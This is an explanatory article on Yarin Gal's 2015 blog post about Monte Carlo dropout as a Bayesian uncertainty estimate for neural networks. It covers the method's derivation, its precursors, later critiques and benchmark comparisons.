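# Yarin Gal's 2015 Blog Post "What My Deep Model Doesn't Know..." and Its Influence

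## What the post argued and the ideas it started from

"What My Deep Model Doesn't Know..." is a blog post about uncertainty in neural networks. Yarin Gal published it on 3 July 2015, while a doctoral student in the machine learning group at the University of Cambridge, to explain to a wider audience research he had done with his supervisor, Zoubin Ghahramani. Their paper, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, had appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2015, with an appendix containing the full derivation, and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. Gal was still correcting the post in late September 2015, and the text now online includes those corrections.

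By 2015 dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, was ubiquitous. Gal's central claim was that people could use it to measure uncertainty in networks they already had. If they left dropout on after training and ran the same input through the network several times, the variation in the answers would show how unsure the network was about that input. Gal wrote that this information comes "for free – without changing a thing". It is free in the sense that nobody has to retrain the network or add parameters to it. The method does not apply to networks trained without dropout, and the repeated runs take computing power, though they can be done in parallel. In the paper, Gal and Ghahramani more soberly promised uncertainty without sacrificing "either computational complexity or test accuracy".

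### Networks, point estimates and dropout

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the results in many different combinations, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each of these small calculations is a unit, and the units' results become the input to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, which is a quantity in regression, such as next year's carbon dioxide level, or a score for each possible label in classification. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the known answers.

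Training produces a single set of weights, so the model gives one output for each input. That output is a point estimate, which comes with no indication of how far off it may be. Gal warns that a classifier's outputs are also not enough to measure the model's uncertainty, even though its final step, the softmax function, turns its scores into numbers that sum to one and look like probabilities. He works through an example later in the post.

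Keeping a single setting of the weights is a problem because many others would have done as well. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* that a large network with limited data usually has many weight settings that fit the training examples almost perfectly, each of which makes different predictions on new data. This is model uncertainty, but the paper was concerned with overfitting. Most of those settings do worse on new data than on the training data because the units have become too finely tuned to the training examples and to one another. The paper proposed dropout as a remedy.

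For each training example, dropout turns off each hidden unit with a 50% chance, so no unit can depend on any particular other unit being present. After training, all the units are used, and their outgoing weights are halved because twice as many are active. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks had been 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers, with a cap on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130, and randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

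Hinton and colleagues had already described dropout as a computationally efficient way to average a huge number of networks that share their weights. They compared it with Bayesian averaging, which weights each model by its probability given the data. They found that the full network with halved weights performed much like an average over many randomly thinned networks, so running the thinned networks seemed unnecessary. But an average does not show how much the networks disagree. Gal and Ghahramani wrote of extracting information that had so far been "thrown away", by which they meant this disagreement.

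### Error bars from a Gaussian process

Gal came to deep learning after several years of work on Gaussian processes, where error bars are routine. The post begins by describing how odd it felt to have only point estimates, which left him unable to tell whether a model was making sensible predictions or "just guessing at random".

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user first chooses a covariance function, a rule for how similar the outputs should be at any two inputs, which determines how smooth or wiggly the plausible curves are. The data then make some curves much more probable than others. The probable curves run close together where there are many data points and spread out in gaps and beyond the last point. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the error bar. How the error bar changes far from the data depends on the covariance function.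 With the popular squared exponential, it grows as one moves away from the data.

Neural networks are still useful because Gaussian processes scale poorly. In the *Introduction* to his later doctoral thesis, Gal writes that Gaussian processes work extremely well on small amounts of low-dimensional data, but that the computation they need in a robot-control method grows with the cube of the number of trials, so ten times as many trials require a thousand times the computation. Researchers had been moving to deep learning for problems that Bayesian methods used to handle, and they were losing the error bars those methods provided.

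### Why anyone would want the uncertainty

Gal's best-known illustration is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It should answer with high confidence when shown a new cat photo, but with very low confidence when shown an ostrich and forced to choose between cat and dog. In the next example, a physician who recommends drugs based on someone's analysis of a patient's record needs to know whether the analyst was certain. The last example is a practitioner who looks at a model's output and wonders whether to collect more diverse data or change the model. If the new inputs lie far from the training data, the practitioner can gather examples from that region.

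These examples give reasons for wanting a measure of uncertainty, but they are not evidence that dropout provides one. No experiment in the post tests a pet classifier on an ostrich or any other foreign object. The examples also require different kinds of information. In the ostrich example, the measure should rise when an input is unfamiliar. The physician cares about everything that could make the analysis wrong, including observation noise, the randomness in the data that more data will not remove. The practitioner needs to know the source of the trouble, since more data will not fix a badly chosen model. Much later, in a passage on agents that learn by trial and error, Gal concedes that the method does not distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty that arises because the network is a poor fit, which is close to the distinction the practitioner needs.

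The animal example reappeared in later work. Gal and Ghahramani reversed it in a conference poster at the end of 2015, also titled *What my deep model doesn't know...*, in which a model is trained to recognise dog breeds and "someone will try to classify a cat". The *Introduction* to the thesis keeps the cat and adds more serious cases, including a fatal crash in which a driver-assistance system failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky.

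### Earlier distributions over weights

The idea of getting error bars from a neural network was almost as old as the modern neural network. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Training uses Bayes' theorem to update an initial guess about the weights (the prior) with the data, which produces a new distribution (the posterior). Each plausible setting of the weights gives its own prediction, and the spread of those predictions is the model uncertainty. Such a network is easy to define, but nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so research on the subject has largely been about ways to approximate it.

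In 1991 John Denker and Yann LeCun, who worked on handwritten digit recognition at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published an early method for giving a neural network's "best guess" an "error bar". In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* they train the network as usual, then ask how far each weight could move before the fit to the training data becomes noticeably worse. They treat the range of acceptable weights as a bell curve centred on the trained value, narrow where the training loss curves steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. To get the variance of an output, they square its sensitivity to each weight, divide by the curvature of the loss and by a factor for overall confidence in the data, and sum over all the weights. A weight therefore adds much to the error bar if the output depends on it heavily and the data constrain it only loosely. Denker and LeCun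 also saw that the output can be uncertain even when the data are noise-free, if there are too few of them. This is the distinction between model uncertainty and observation noise, though they don't use those terms.

David MacKay, then at the California Institute of Technology, built a fuller framework on this approximation. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991) and the longer *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) derived error bars on weights and outputs and a principled way to choose between networks of different sizes. Radford Neal in Toronto distrusted the bell curve and instead drew samples of the weights by simulating a kind of physical motion through the space of possible settings. *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1996) reported that Bayesian methods of this kind allow the use of complex networks without fear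 of overfitting. Gal's thesis chapter on this history, *The Language of Uncertainty*, records that Neal could reproduce only some of MacKay's experiments, presumably because the bell curve was too crude. However, Neal's sampler does not scale to large data, because every step needs calculations over the whole dataset.

Neal (1994) also found the link between neural networks and Gaussian processes that made Gal's claim conceivable. If the weights leading to the output have a Gaussian prior, the distribution over functions becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. This result had little practical use because, as Gal and Ghahramani note, the properties of a Gaussian process do not easily carry over from the infinite limit to a finite network. They wanted a connection that held for networks of ordinary size.

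The other line of work was variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of some simpler family of distributions. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied it to networks with one hidden layer in 1993. David Barber and Christopher Bishop improved on this in 1998 by tracking how the weights vary together, but this required a table whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. Alex Graves revived the approach in 2011 with *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*. He observed that it had "not seen widespread use" in eighteen years, and blamed the integrals, which were hard to solve even for simple networks, so he estimated them by random sampling. On a speech recognition task, a network of about 140,000 weights trained this way got 23.8% of speech sounds wrong, against 27.1% with ordinary training. For predictions, Graves recommended using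 only the most probable weights, which worked well enough. As with dropout, the randomness was used only in training, so the predictions came without error bars.

Two other papers came out within weeks of Gal and Ghahramani's. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015), from Google DeepMind, trained a mean and a spread for every weight and used them to express uncertainty where data were sparse. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) also interpreted dropout as Bayesian, giving its own account of a variant that uses Gaussian noise, but its main aims were faster training and dropout rates learned during training.

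Gal wrote that these models "haven't really caught-on" because they are very difficult to work with and often need many more parameters. The models do need more parameters, but whether that was a drawback was open to argument. Blundell and colleagues presented it as an advantage, since their method "only doubles" the number of parameters and in return trains an unlimited number of networks. Gal and Ghahramani called the increase prohibitive, and added that such models take longer to train and bring no improvement over existing techniques. The lack of improvement looks like the more damaging complaint. Even Kingma and colleagues, who had every reason to favor Bayesian methods, conceded that these had not yet been shown to beat simpler ones such as plain dropout. Practitioners were being asked to replace a working training procedure with a harder one and get about the same accuracy. It was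 much easier to persuade them to use error bars that required no such replacement.

Gal's post originally credited MacKay with first proposing to place distributions over weights. After LeCun commented on the post, Gal added a bracketed note tracing the idea back through Denker and LeCun (1991) to Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla (1989) and Denker and others (1987), and admitted that he had not read the 1987 paper in depth. He left the sentence crediting MacKay in place, although the note contradicts it. He corrected the history in his thesis, where *The Language of Uncertainty* starts in 1987 and names the paper by Tishby, Levin and Solla as the earliest he could find that describes what people would now call a Bayesian neural network, though that paper does not address how to do the computation in practice.

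### How the post teaches

Gal writes informally and in the first person. He reports that people call his group "the most Bayesian machine learning group in the world", admits to "joining the party very late", and refers to "my beloved Gaussian processes". Fitting one dataset took him five minutes with a Gaussian process and three days with dropout networks. His examples of what a learning robot might do are cleaning your apartment and eliminating humanity. He writes that a good model, asked about a point far from its data, should reply that it will guess if forced, "but actually I have no idea what's going on".

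Gal presents the post as the result of trying to understand why deep learning works so well, and uncertainty as a surprise along the way. His next post, *The Science of Deep Learning*, likewise describes the earlier post as a theoretical explanation of why dropout succeeds in reducing overfitting.

Readers who already know dropout and Gaussian processes can skip the post's introductions to them. The post gives seven lines of Python for trying the method, but a small error makes them fail if copied as they stand: the code collects its results under one name and reads them under another. Gal also built live demos on a JavaScript library by Andrej Karpathy. In the first, a tiny network trains in the reader's browser. A black line shows the latest random pass through the network, a blue line shows the average of the last hundred, and bands of blue shading show the uncertainty as it changes. The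 second demo shows two learning agents side by side. Gal hides the mathematics meant to justify the method behind a link because, he explains, the long equations spoil the page layout on phones.

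## How the post gets uncertainty out of dropout

Gal runs each input through the trained network T times with dropout still on. Each run, or forward pass, drops a different random set of units. He takes the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani named this MC dropout, after the Monte Carlo method of estimating a quantity from random samples.

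Averaging a network's predictions over repeated runs with dropout was already familiar from the work of Hinton and his colleagues. Gal also measured the spread of those predictions and gave a reason for treating it as uncertainty.

### The calculation

For a regression network with a single output, write ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on for the outputs of the T passes. Then:

mean = (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ_T) / T

variance = 1/τ + (ŷ₁² + ŷ₂² + … + ŷ_T²) / T − mean²

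The last two terms of the variance are just the ordinary variance of the outputs, which stands for model uncertainty. The first term, 1/τ, is the variance of the observation noise, and it is the same for every input. Its inverse τ is the model's precision, which Gal works out from the settings used in training:

τ = l²p / (2Nλ)

- N is the number of training examples.
- λ is the weight decay, the strength of a penalty on large weights that people commonly add during training to limit overfitting.
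- p is the probability of keeping a unit, not of dropping it.
- l is the prior length-scale, the user's belief about how quickly the function varies. A short length-scale suits a wiggly function and a long one suits a smooth function.

Suppose p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 200 and λ = 0.0001. Then τ = 0.9/0.04 = 22.5, and the noise variance 1/τ is about 0.044. If five passes give 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, the prediction is their mean, 1, and their variance is 0.02. Adding the noise variance gives a total of 0.064, or a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the passes give 3, −1, 1, 2 and 0 instead, the prediction is still 1, but the total variance is 2.044 and the standard deviation is about 1.43.

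It is easy to get τ wrong. Gal warns that most software uses p for the probability of dropping a unit, whereas his formula uses it for the probability of keeping one. Entering 0.1 instead of 0.9 makes the noise variance nine times too large. The 2 in the formula assumes a training loss that halves the squared error. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) adds that the 2 should be removed if the software uses the plain mean squared error, as many packages do. In the example, that would halve the noise variance to 0.022.

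On 29 September 2015, nearly three months after publishing the post, Gal added a note that he had fixed a "typo" in the calculation of τ, and that people with small datasets should now get much better uncertainty estimates. He did not record the earlier formula, so the size of the error is unclear. The error affected only the constant noise term, so anyone who had used the spread of the passes alone did not need to correct their results.

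Even the corrected noise term depends on a guess for l. Doubling l in the example cuts the noise variance to 0.011, although neither the data nor the network has changed. With the original l and the same λ, ten times as much data would raise the variance to 0.44, although collecting more data does not make the measurements noisier. So λ has to shrink as N grows for the formula to make sense. In his thesis, Gal suggests setting l by judgement or choosing the value that best predicts held-out data.

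Classification does not need the noise term. The user averages the softmax outputs of the passes, but the average does not always show where the uncertainty comes from. In one of the thesis's examples, every pass gives a picture a 50% chance of being a dog. In another, half the passes give it a 100% chance of being a dog and the other half a 100% chance of being a cat. The average is 50% in both cases, so any measure of uncertainty based only on the average is the same too. Gal therefore also uses mutual information, which is the uncertainty of the averaged output minus the mean uncertainty of the individual passes. It is zero in the first example and at its highest in the second, so it isolates model uncertainty.

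### Why this might count as inference

Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Each random mask, the list of which units stay and which are dropped, therefore produces a particular set of weights. A network with dropout on is thus a probability distribution q over sets of weights, in which each unit's outgoing weights take their trained values with probability p and are otherwise zero.

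Variational inference usually measures how far q is from the posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising the sum of two terms that do not involve the posterior. One is how badly networks drawn from q fit the data on average. The other is the KL divergence between q and the prior, which keeps q from fitting the data too closely.

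In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani match both quantities to parts of dropout training. Averaging the fit over every possible mask would take far too long, so they draw one random mask per example and use the error of the resulting network, as an ordinary dropout training step does. For the other quantity, they assume a Gaussian prior on the weights and find that the divergence is roughly a weight decay term, l²p/2 times the sum of the squared weights, plus terms that do not depend on the trained values. Dividing both quantities by τN gives the standard training objective, provided that λ = l²p/(2Nτ). Solving this for τ gives the formula in the post.

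On this account, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted q, and each pass with dropout on draws one network from it. The link to Gaussian processes comes from a covariance function that Gal and Ghahramani define. It compares two inputs by how similarly random hidden units respond to them, averaged over infinitely many units. A network with K hidden units averages over those K units instead. The covariance function depends on the network's non-linear function, so the choice of non-linear function affects the shape of the error bars.

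Gal introduces the derivation in the post by promising to show why dropout networks are "identical to variational inference in Gaussian processes". In the paper, he and Ghahramani write that such a network is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" to a deep Gaussian process (several Gaussian processes stacked in layers). Dropout matches one way of approximating a Gaussian process's error bars, with a very restricted q, so the paper's wording is better than "identical", which could suggest that dropout gives the same error bars as a Gaussian process. Gal says later in the post that the resulting distribution is not a Gaussian process. Even the match with the approximation is inexact, because the weight-decay term is only roughly equal to the divergence, and only when the network has many hidden units.

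The derivation also assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Many image networks of the time, including the digit classifier in the post, used it only near the end. Gal explains in the thesis that the earlier layers then act as a fixed transformation of the data, and only the later ones form a Bayesian neural network. The passes therefore don't capture uncertainty about the earlier layers, where most of the shape recognition happens.

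Gal argues that dropout prevents overfitting because it averages over many possible weights. He writes that "dropout works despite the noise it introduces", contrary to the common view that the noise itself helps. In his view, the noise is a side effect of estimating the average by random sampling, and computing the average exactly would remove the noise but keep the benefit. He suggests that this may explain why dropout does poorly in networks that are small relative to their dataset, where the sampling noise is presumably too large. He offers no experiment that separates the effect of averaging from the effect of the noise.

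### The fixed dropout rate

The user chooses the dropout rate, the share of units to drop, beforehand, since the derivation doesn't determine it. This rate controls how much the masks vary. In the post, Gal asks why the spread should mean anything if training changes only the weights and never the randomness of the masks. He answers that in a deep enough network the weights adjust until the output varies by about the right amount, so tuning the dropout rates is "not that important as long as they are sensible".

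Ian Osband of DeepMind disagreed, and had already criticised dropout as an approximation to the posterior in a 2016 note, *Risk Versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the spread unchanged. Training minimises the average error per example plus a penalty on the weights. Duplicating every example does not change that average, so the best weights and the spread stay the same. An agent that relies on dropout therefore cannot distinguish data it has seen once from data it has seen a thousand times.

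They call their result "somewhat contrived", and it does assume that weight decay stays fixed as the data grow, whereas it should decrease under the formula for τ. But reducing the weight decay does not solve the problem. Suppose a network has a single weight, kept with 90% probability, and the data follow y = 2x exactly. With plenty of data and almost no weight decay, training sets the weight to 2. At x = 1, 90% of passes give 2 and the rest give 0, so the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. A million more examples would not change either number, but the true posterior would shrink to almost a single point.

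This example gives the network no way to adjust, so it does not refute Gal's answer for deep networks. He gives a better version of that answer in his thesis, where he argues that if only the first layer is random, the later layers can in principle reshape its fixed randomness into any distribution, wide or narrow. He concedes that this would sacrifice the model uncertainty in the later layers. The argument also shows only that a network could produce the right spread, not that training will lead it to do so.

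By then he had largely changed his mind about the rate. He writes in a footnote in the thesis that well-calibrated uncertainty requires tuning the dropout rate as well as the weights. He also proves that in linear regression with unlimited data, tuning brings the rate to zero and q shrinks to a point, as it should.

Tuning the dropout rate was awkward because the variational objective did not always favour the rate that gave the best predictions. Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at various rates, and compared the objective with how well the networks predicted test data. When he set τ to 50 or 20, the two agreed. When he set it to 10, the objective favoured dropping half the units over dropping none, although dropping half gave worse predictions. He called the result "perplexing" and listed several possible explanations, including that the dropout rate might be part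 of the model and not the approximation, in which case the objective should not be used to choose it.

Near the end of the thesis he nevertheless proposes a way to learn the dropout rate during training. This requires adding a term to the objective that favours rates near one half, where the masks are most random. The term's influence grows with the size of the network and shrinks as the number of examples increases, so more data can push the rate down. This addresses Osband's objection, because duplicating the dataset would now weaken the term.

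Ordinary training needs gradual changes, but a mask of zeros and ones cannot change gradually with the dropout rate. Gal therefore replaces the mask with values from the Concrete distribution, which are usually very close to zero or one but vary smoothly with the rate. He published the method in 2017 with Jiri Hron and Alex Kendall as *Concrete Dropout*.

In his thesis, Gal tested learning the dropout rate on points scattered around a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 1. As he went from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 in most layers to between 0.1 and 0.2. The model uncertainty also fell, as it should, but at 10,000 points it was still more than half as large as the noise. That much data should leave almost no model uncertainty for a straight line. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but point out that there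 is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

### Whether MC dropout is Bayesian

Other critics challenged the derivation itself. Ghahramani co-authored the most striking critique, *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), with Hron and Matthews. It describes two faults, only one of which affects the post's method.

The fault that does not affect MC dropout concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers from a bell curve instead of switching them off. Kingma and colleagues had given this variant a Bayesian reading using a prior whose total probability is infinite. Hron and colleagues show that the posterior then generally has infinite total probability too, so there is nothing for q to approximate. Gal and Ghahramani used an ordinary Gaussian prior, which does not have this problem. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017),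 an earlier workshop version by the same three researchers, is therefore not an argument against MC dropout in general, though its title makes it easy to cite as one.

The other fault does apply to the post. With dropout, q puts all its probability on a finite number of weight settings, one for each mask. The true posterior is continuous, so any finite set of settings has zero probability under it. The KL divergence between the two is therefore undefined, and training cannot be minimising it.

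Gal and Ghahramani knew about this difficulty. In their appendix, they replace each point of q with a very narrow bell curve and note that the divergence goes to infinity as the width goes to zero. They then set the width to the smallest difference a computer can represent and treat the resulting large number as a constant. In his thesis, Gal instead tries a prior defined only on the numbers a computer can store. Hron and colleagues prove that both repairs lead to the same well-defined objective, which they call the quasi-KL divergence.

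This changes little for someone who only wants predictions, because the constant does not depend on the trained weights, so training and the forward passes are the same as before. It matters more to anyone who uses the value of the objective to compare models. Gal found that with a narrow enough bell curve, optimising the objective would give an enormous length-scale regardless of the data. More broadly, dropout's approximation can no longer be described as close to the posterior in KL divergence, and the replacement measure does not yet have the same theory behind it.

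In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) test the approximation on problems where they can calculate the exact answer. They work in medical imaging, where they describe MC dropout as a mainstream "free lunch". Their main test is a regression with ten weights and a known noise level, for which the exact posterior has a formula. Dropout can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions in this test, and none is the true one, so MC dropout gives the true model zero probability. Every bell-curve approximation they tried gives it some probability.

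They drop individual weights, while the post drops whole units, but this makes no difference in this regression because each unit has only one outgoing weight. A more serious weakness is that the test is easy to fail. An ordinary network with a single set of weights also gives the true model zero probability, and so would any finite collection of networks, however good. The test does not measure how close the 1,024 functions are to the truth, which is what a user would care about.

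Their other argument is stronger. All 1,024 functions come from one set of trained weights with some of them set to zero, so where the alternatives lie depends on how dropout works rather than on what the data leave uncertain. Their probabilities depend on a dropout rate that the user picked. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating it, in effect adding a prior belief that some weights are zero and never updating that belief. This is close to one of Gal's own explanations for his puzzling results with the dropout rate. The argument is weaker when the rate is learned from the data, although the alternatives still all come from one set of weights.

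Gal never claimed that q closely matched the posterior. In the post he calls the resulting estimates "reasonably good" and expects other distributions to improve on them. In the thesis he calls q "crude" but says it still outperformed comparable methods. That is a fair defence of a practical tool, since an approximation can be wrong in its details and still give wider error bars where the model is more likely to be wrong. But this defence rests on experiments, not on the derivation, so it gives users no reason to trust the size of an error bar in a new setting.

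Gal's advice in the thesis is consistent with this. He warns that the uncertainty is not calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities need not match how often the model is right, and that its scale can differ between datasets. He recommends comparing the model's uncertainty on each new input with its uncertainty on a held-out validation set. A standard deviation of 5 suggests high uncertainty if nearly all the validation examples have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but relative confidence if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15.

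## What the post's examples show and how they held up

Gal tried MC dropout on four problems in the post: extending a record of carbon dioxide levels, filling gaps in a record of the sun's output, reading handwritten digits and steering a simulated agent. The examples are small, and he judged most of the results by eye. Other researchers later ran harder tests of the same kinds.

### Predicting beyond the data

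The carbon dioxide measurements come from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. They rise over the years and swing with the seasons. Gal and Ghahramani took about 200 of them, trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, and used them to predict levels well past the last training point. No network continued the seasonal swings. A five-layer network run in the usual way, with dropout off, predicted the average of the data for a distant point, with no indication that this was a guess.

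With dropout on, the outputs of repeated passes through the same network spread further apart as the input moved away from the data. This network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. When Gal instead used TanH units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, the spread did not keep growing. He and Ghahramani had to magnify it to make it visible on the plot.

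Gal attributes the difference to the covariance functions that ReLU and TanH units correspond to. Another, more direct explanation is that an active ReLU's output keeps growing in proportion to the input far from the data, so dropping that unit changes the prediction more and more. A TanH unit has already levelled off, so dropping it has about the same effect however far away the input is. The widening error bars therefore come largely from the shape of the ReLU. They are sensible here, but they don't show that the network can recognise unfamiliar inputs in general.

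Other choices mattered less. TanH networks trained with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended up with nearly the same uncertainty, and four layers gave the same result as five. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but got a reasonable estimate from 10. Gal writes in the post that a single hidden layer works just as well, but he and Ghahramani report in the paper that they could not fit the data with fewer layers.

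### Filling gaps in the data

The other regression example uses a reconstruction of the sun's past output with some sections missing. A Gaussian process fitted the remaining points closely, and its error bars widened over the missing sections. A dropout network with five hidden layers of ReLUs also fitted the data very well, but its error bars were narrower. Gal called this "a well known limitation of variational approximations". The KL divergence heavily penalises an approximation for including functions that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for leaving out functions that the posterior allows. The best-scoring approximation therefore tends to be too narrow.

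Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a more specific limit for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs that drop hidden units but not inputs. In these networks, the error bar at any point between two others can't be wider than the wider of the two. The output is a weighted sum of the units' values, and dropout keeps or drops each unit independently, so the variance of the output is a sum with one term per unit, the square of the unit's value times a positive constant. Each unit's value is zero on one side of some point and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square never curves downwards, and neither does the sum. If the error bars are narrow on both sides of a gap in the data, they must therefore be narrow all the way across, whatever the training procedure or prior.

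Gal's solar network was deeper, so this proof does not cover it. Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers, and no dropout on the inputs, dropout can produce almost any pattern of predictions and error bars. But in their experiments, training did not find the right one. They trained networks on two separate clusters of points and compared the results with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Between the clusters, MC dropout's error bars were often about ten times too narrow, and adding layers did not help. Even when they started variational training from a solution with wide error bars between the clusters, training removed them, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

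Gal's regression networks also applied dropout to their inputs, which causes a different problem. If the only input is a date and the dropout rate is 0.1, a tenth of the passes receive no date and give the same range of answers for every date. When the true values at two dates are far apart, those passes must be badly wrong for at least one of them, so the error bar at that date cannot be small. Foong and colleagues showed that adding layers does not remove this problem.

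Yingzhen Li and Gal had already proposed changing the objective in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017). Alpha-divergences measure how far apart two distributions are, and alpha controls which mismatches count most. As alpha approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary variational inference. Higher values penalise an approximation more for leaving out plausible functions, which should widen the error bars. This could help deep networks, where a better approximation exists but training misses it, but it cannot help the one-layer network in the proof, where no better dropout approximation exists. Because the method changes the training objective, a network already trained with standard dropout would have to be retrained to get these uncertainty estimates.

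Depth may help more than Foong and colleagues found. In an experiment in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a network with three hidden layers was much less certain inside a gap in the data than a network with one, though still more certain than Neal's slower sampling method. These networks gave each weight its own bell curve instead of using dropout, so the result only suggests that deep dropout networks might improve in the same way.

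Doing well on standard benchmarks does not guarantee useful error bars either. Gal updated the post in September 2015 to point readers to new comparisons in the paper. On ten regression datasets, dropout gave the true answers a higher probability, on average, than either Graves's variational method or the newer probabilistic backpropagation. One of the ten datasets describes naval propulsion systems, and Foong and colleagues used the same 11,934 records to test active learning, in which the model chooses its own training data. Each model started with five labelled records, then added the record it was most uncertain about, repeating this step 50 times.

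For the Gaussian process, choosing records this way cut the final error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for records picked at random. (A model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1.) For MC dropout with one hidden layer, it raised the error from 0.22 to 0.69. The network's uncertainty stayed high for groups of records that had already been sampled heavily, so more records kept being chosen from those groups. With three hidden layers, choosing records this way reduced the error slightly, from 0.43 to 0.38. These results weaken the case for using MC dropout's uncertainty to decide what data to collect next, as the practitioner in Gal's introduction hoped to do.

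### The jagged curves

The black line in the post's regression demo is jagged. Gal explained such lines in October 2016, when he put his thesis online. His code had drawn a new dropout mask for every point along the horizontal axis. Each mask defines a different function, so the line combines single points from many functions instead of showing one function drawn from the network's distribution, as readers might assume. Keeping one mask for the whole line gives a smooth curve.

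The predictions and error bars in the earlier plots were unaffected, because the mean and variance at each input depend only on the passes at that input. Separate masks even make those estimates slightly more accurate. The old lines also touched the horizontal axis whenever a mask dropped the network's only input, so Gal stopped dropping the input in the new plots.

The jagged lines may have hurt the method's credibility somewhat. Earlier in 2016, Osband, Blundell and colleagues complained in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that samples from dropout were "very spiky" and looked nothing like sensible draws from a posterior. Redrawing the masks probably explains the spikiness, but it does not explain their other complaints. When they trained a network on 20 noisy points with a gap in the middle, its average prediction in the gap went far outside the range of the data, and the spread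 of its predictions almost vanished near the data.

Osband and colleagues found the same collapse in Gal's own online demo. Where the measurements at similar inputs varied wildly, all the passes predicted the average measurement. This is partly correct, since many noisy measurements can determine an average quite precisely, and the noise belongs in the separate 1/τ term. But that term is constant, so it cannot show that one region is noisier than another. Osband and colleagues accept that any method that assumes constant noise would have this problem.

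### Why a softmax probability is not enough

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as cat or dog. It computes a score for cat relative to dog, and softmax turns this score into the probability of a cat. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. For an unfamiliar photograph, five passes with dropout on give scores of 12, 8, 2, −4 and −8. The average score is 2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88. An ordinary network, run once with dropout off, would give roughly the same result. But if softmax is applied to each score before averaging, the probabilities are about 1.00, 1.00, 0.88, 0.02 and 0.00, and their average is 0.58.

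The two answers differ because softmax levels off. A score of 12 pulls the average score up much more than a score of 8 does, but the two scores give almost the same probability. But averaging the probabilities only helps if the passes disagree. If all five passes gave an ostrich a cat score of 12, the average probability that it was a cat would still be close to 1.

For his digit example, Gal trained LeNet, a small image network designed by LeCun and others, with dropout only before the last layer of weights. He then took 12 pictures of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the one before, and ran each through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For pictures in the middle of the sequence, the probability of a 5 ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 across passes. Gal and Ghahramani suggest asking a person to label such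 an image. But Gal reports low uncertainty about the 7 for the most rotated pictures. These still show a 1, so the network was consistently wrong and MC dropout did not flag the error.

One rotated digit can't show how often this happens. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* The strongest rival to MC dropout was the deep ensemble, for which they trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged the networks' probabilities. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a gap of 0.2. The table gives the median error across the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which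 a quarter of them exceeded. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object and ImageNet has a thousand.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| MC dropout throughout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

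Using MC dropout throughout the network was a large improvement on an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 its median was as good as the ensemble's. The ensemble performed much better under the worst distortions. Using dropout only before the last layer, as Gal had set up LeNet, gave no improvement on CIFAR-10.

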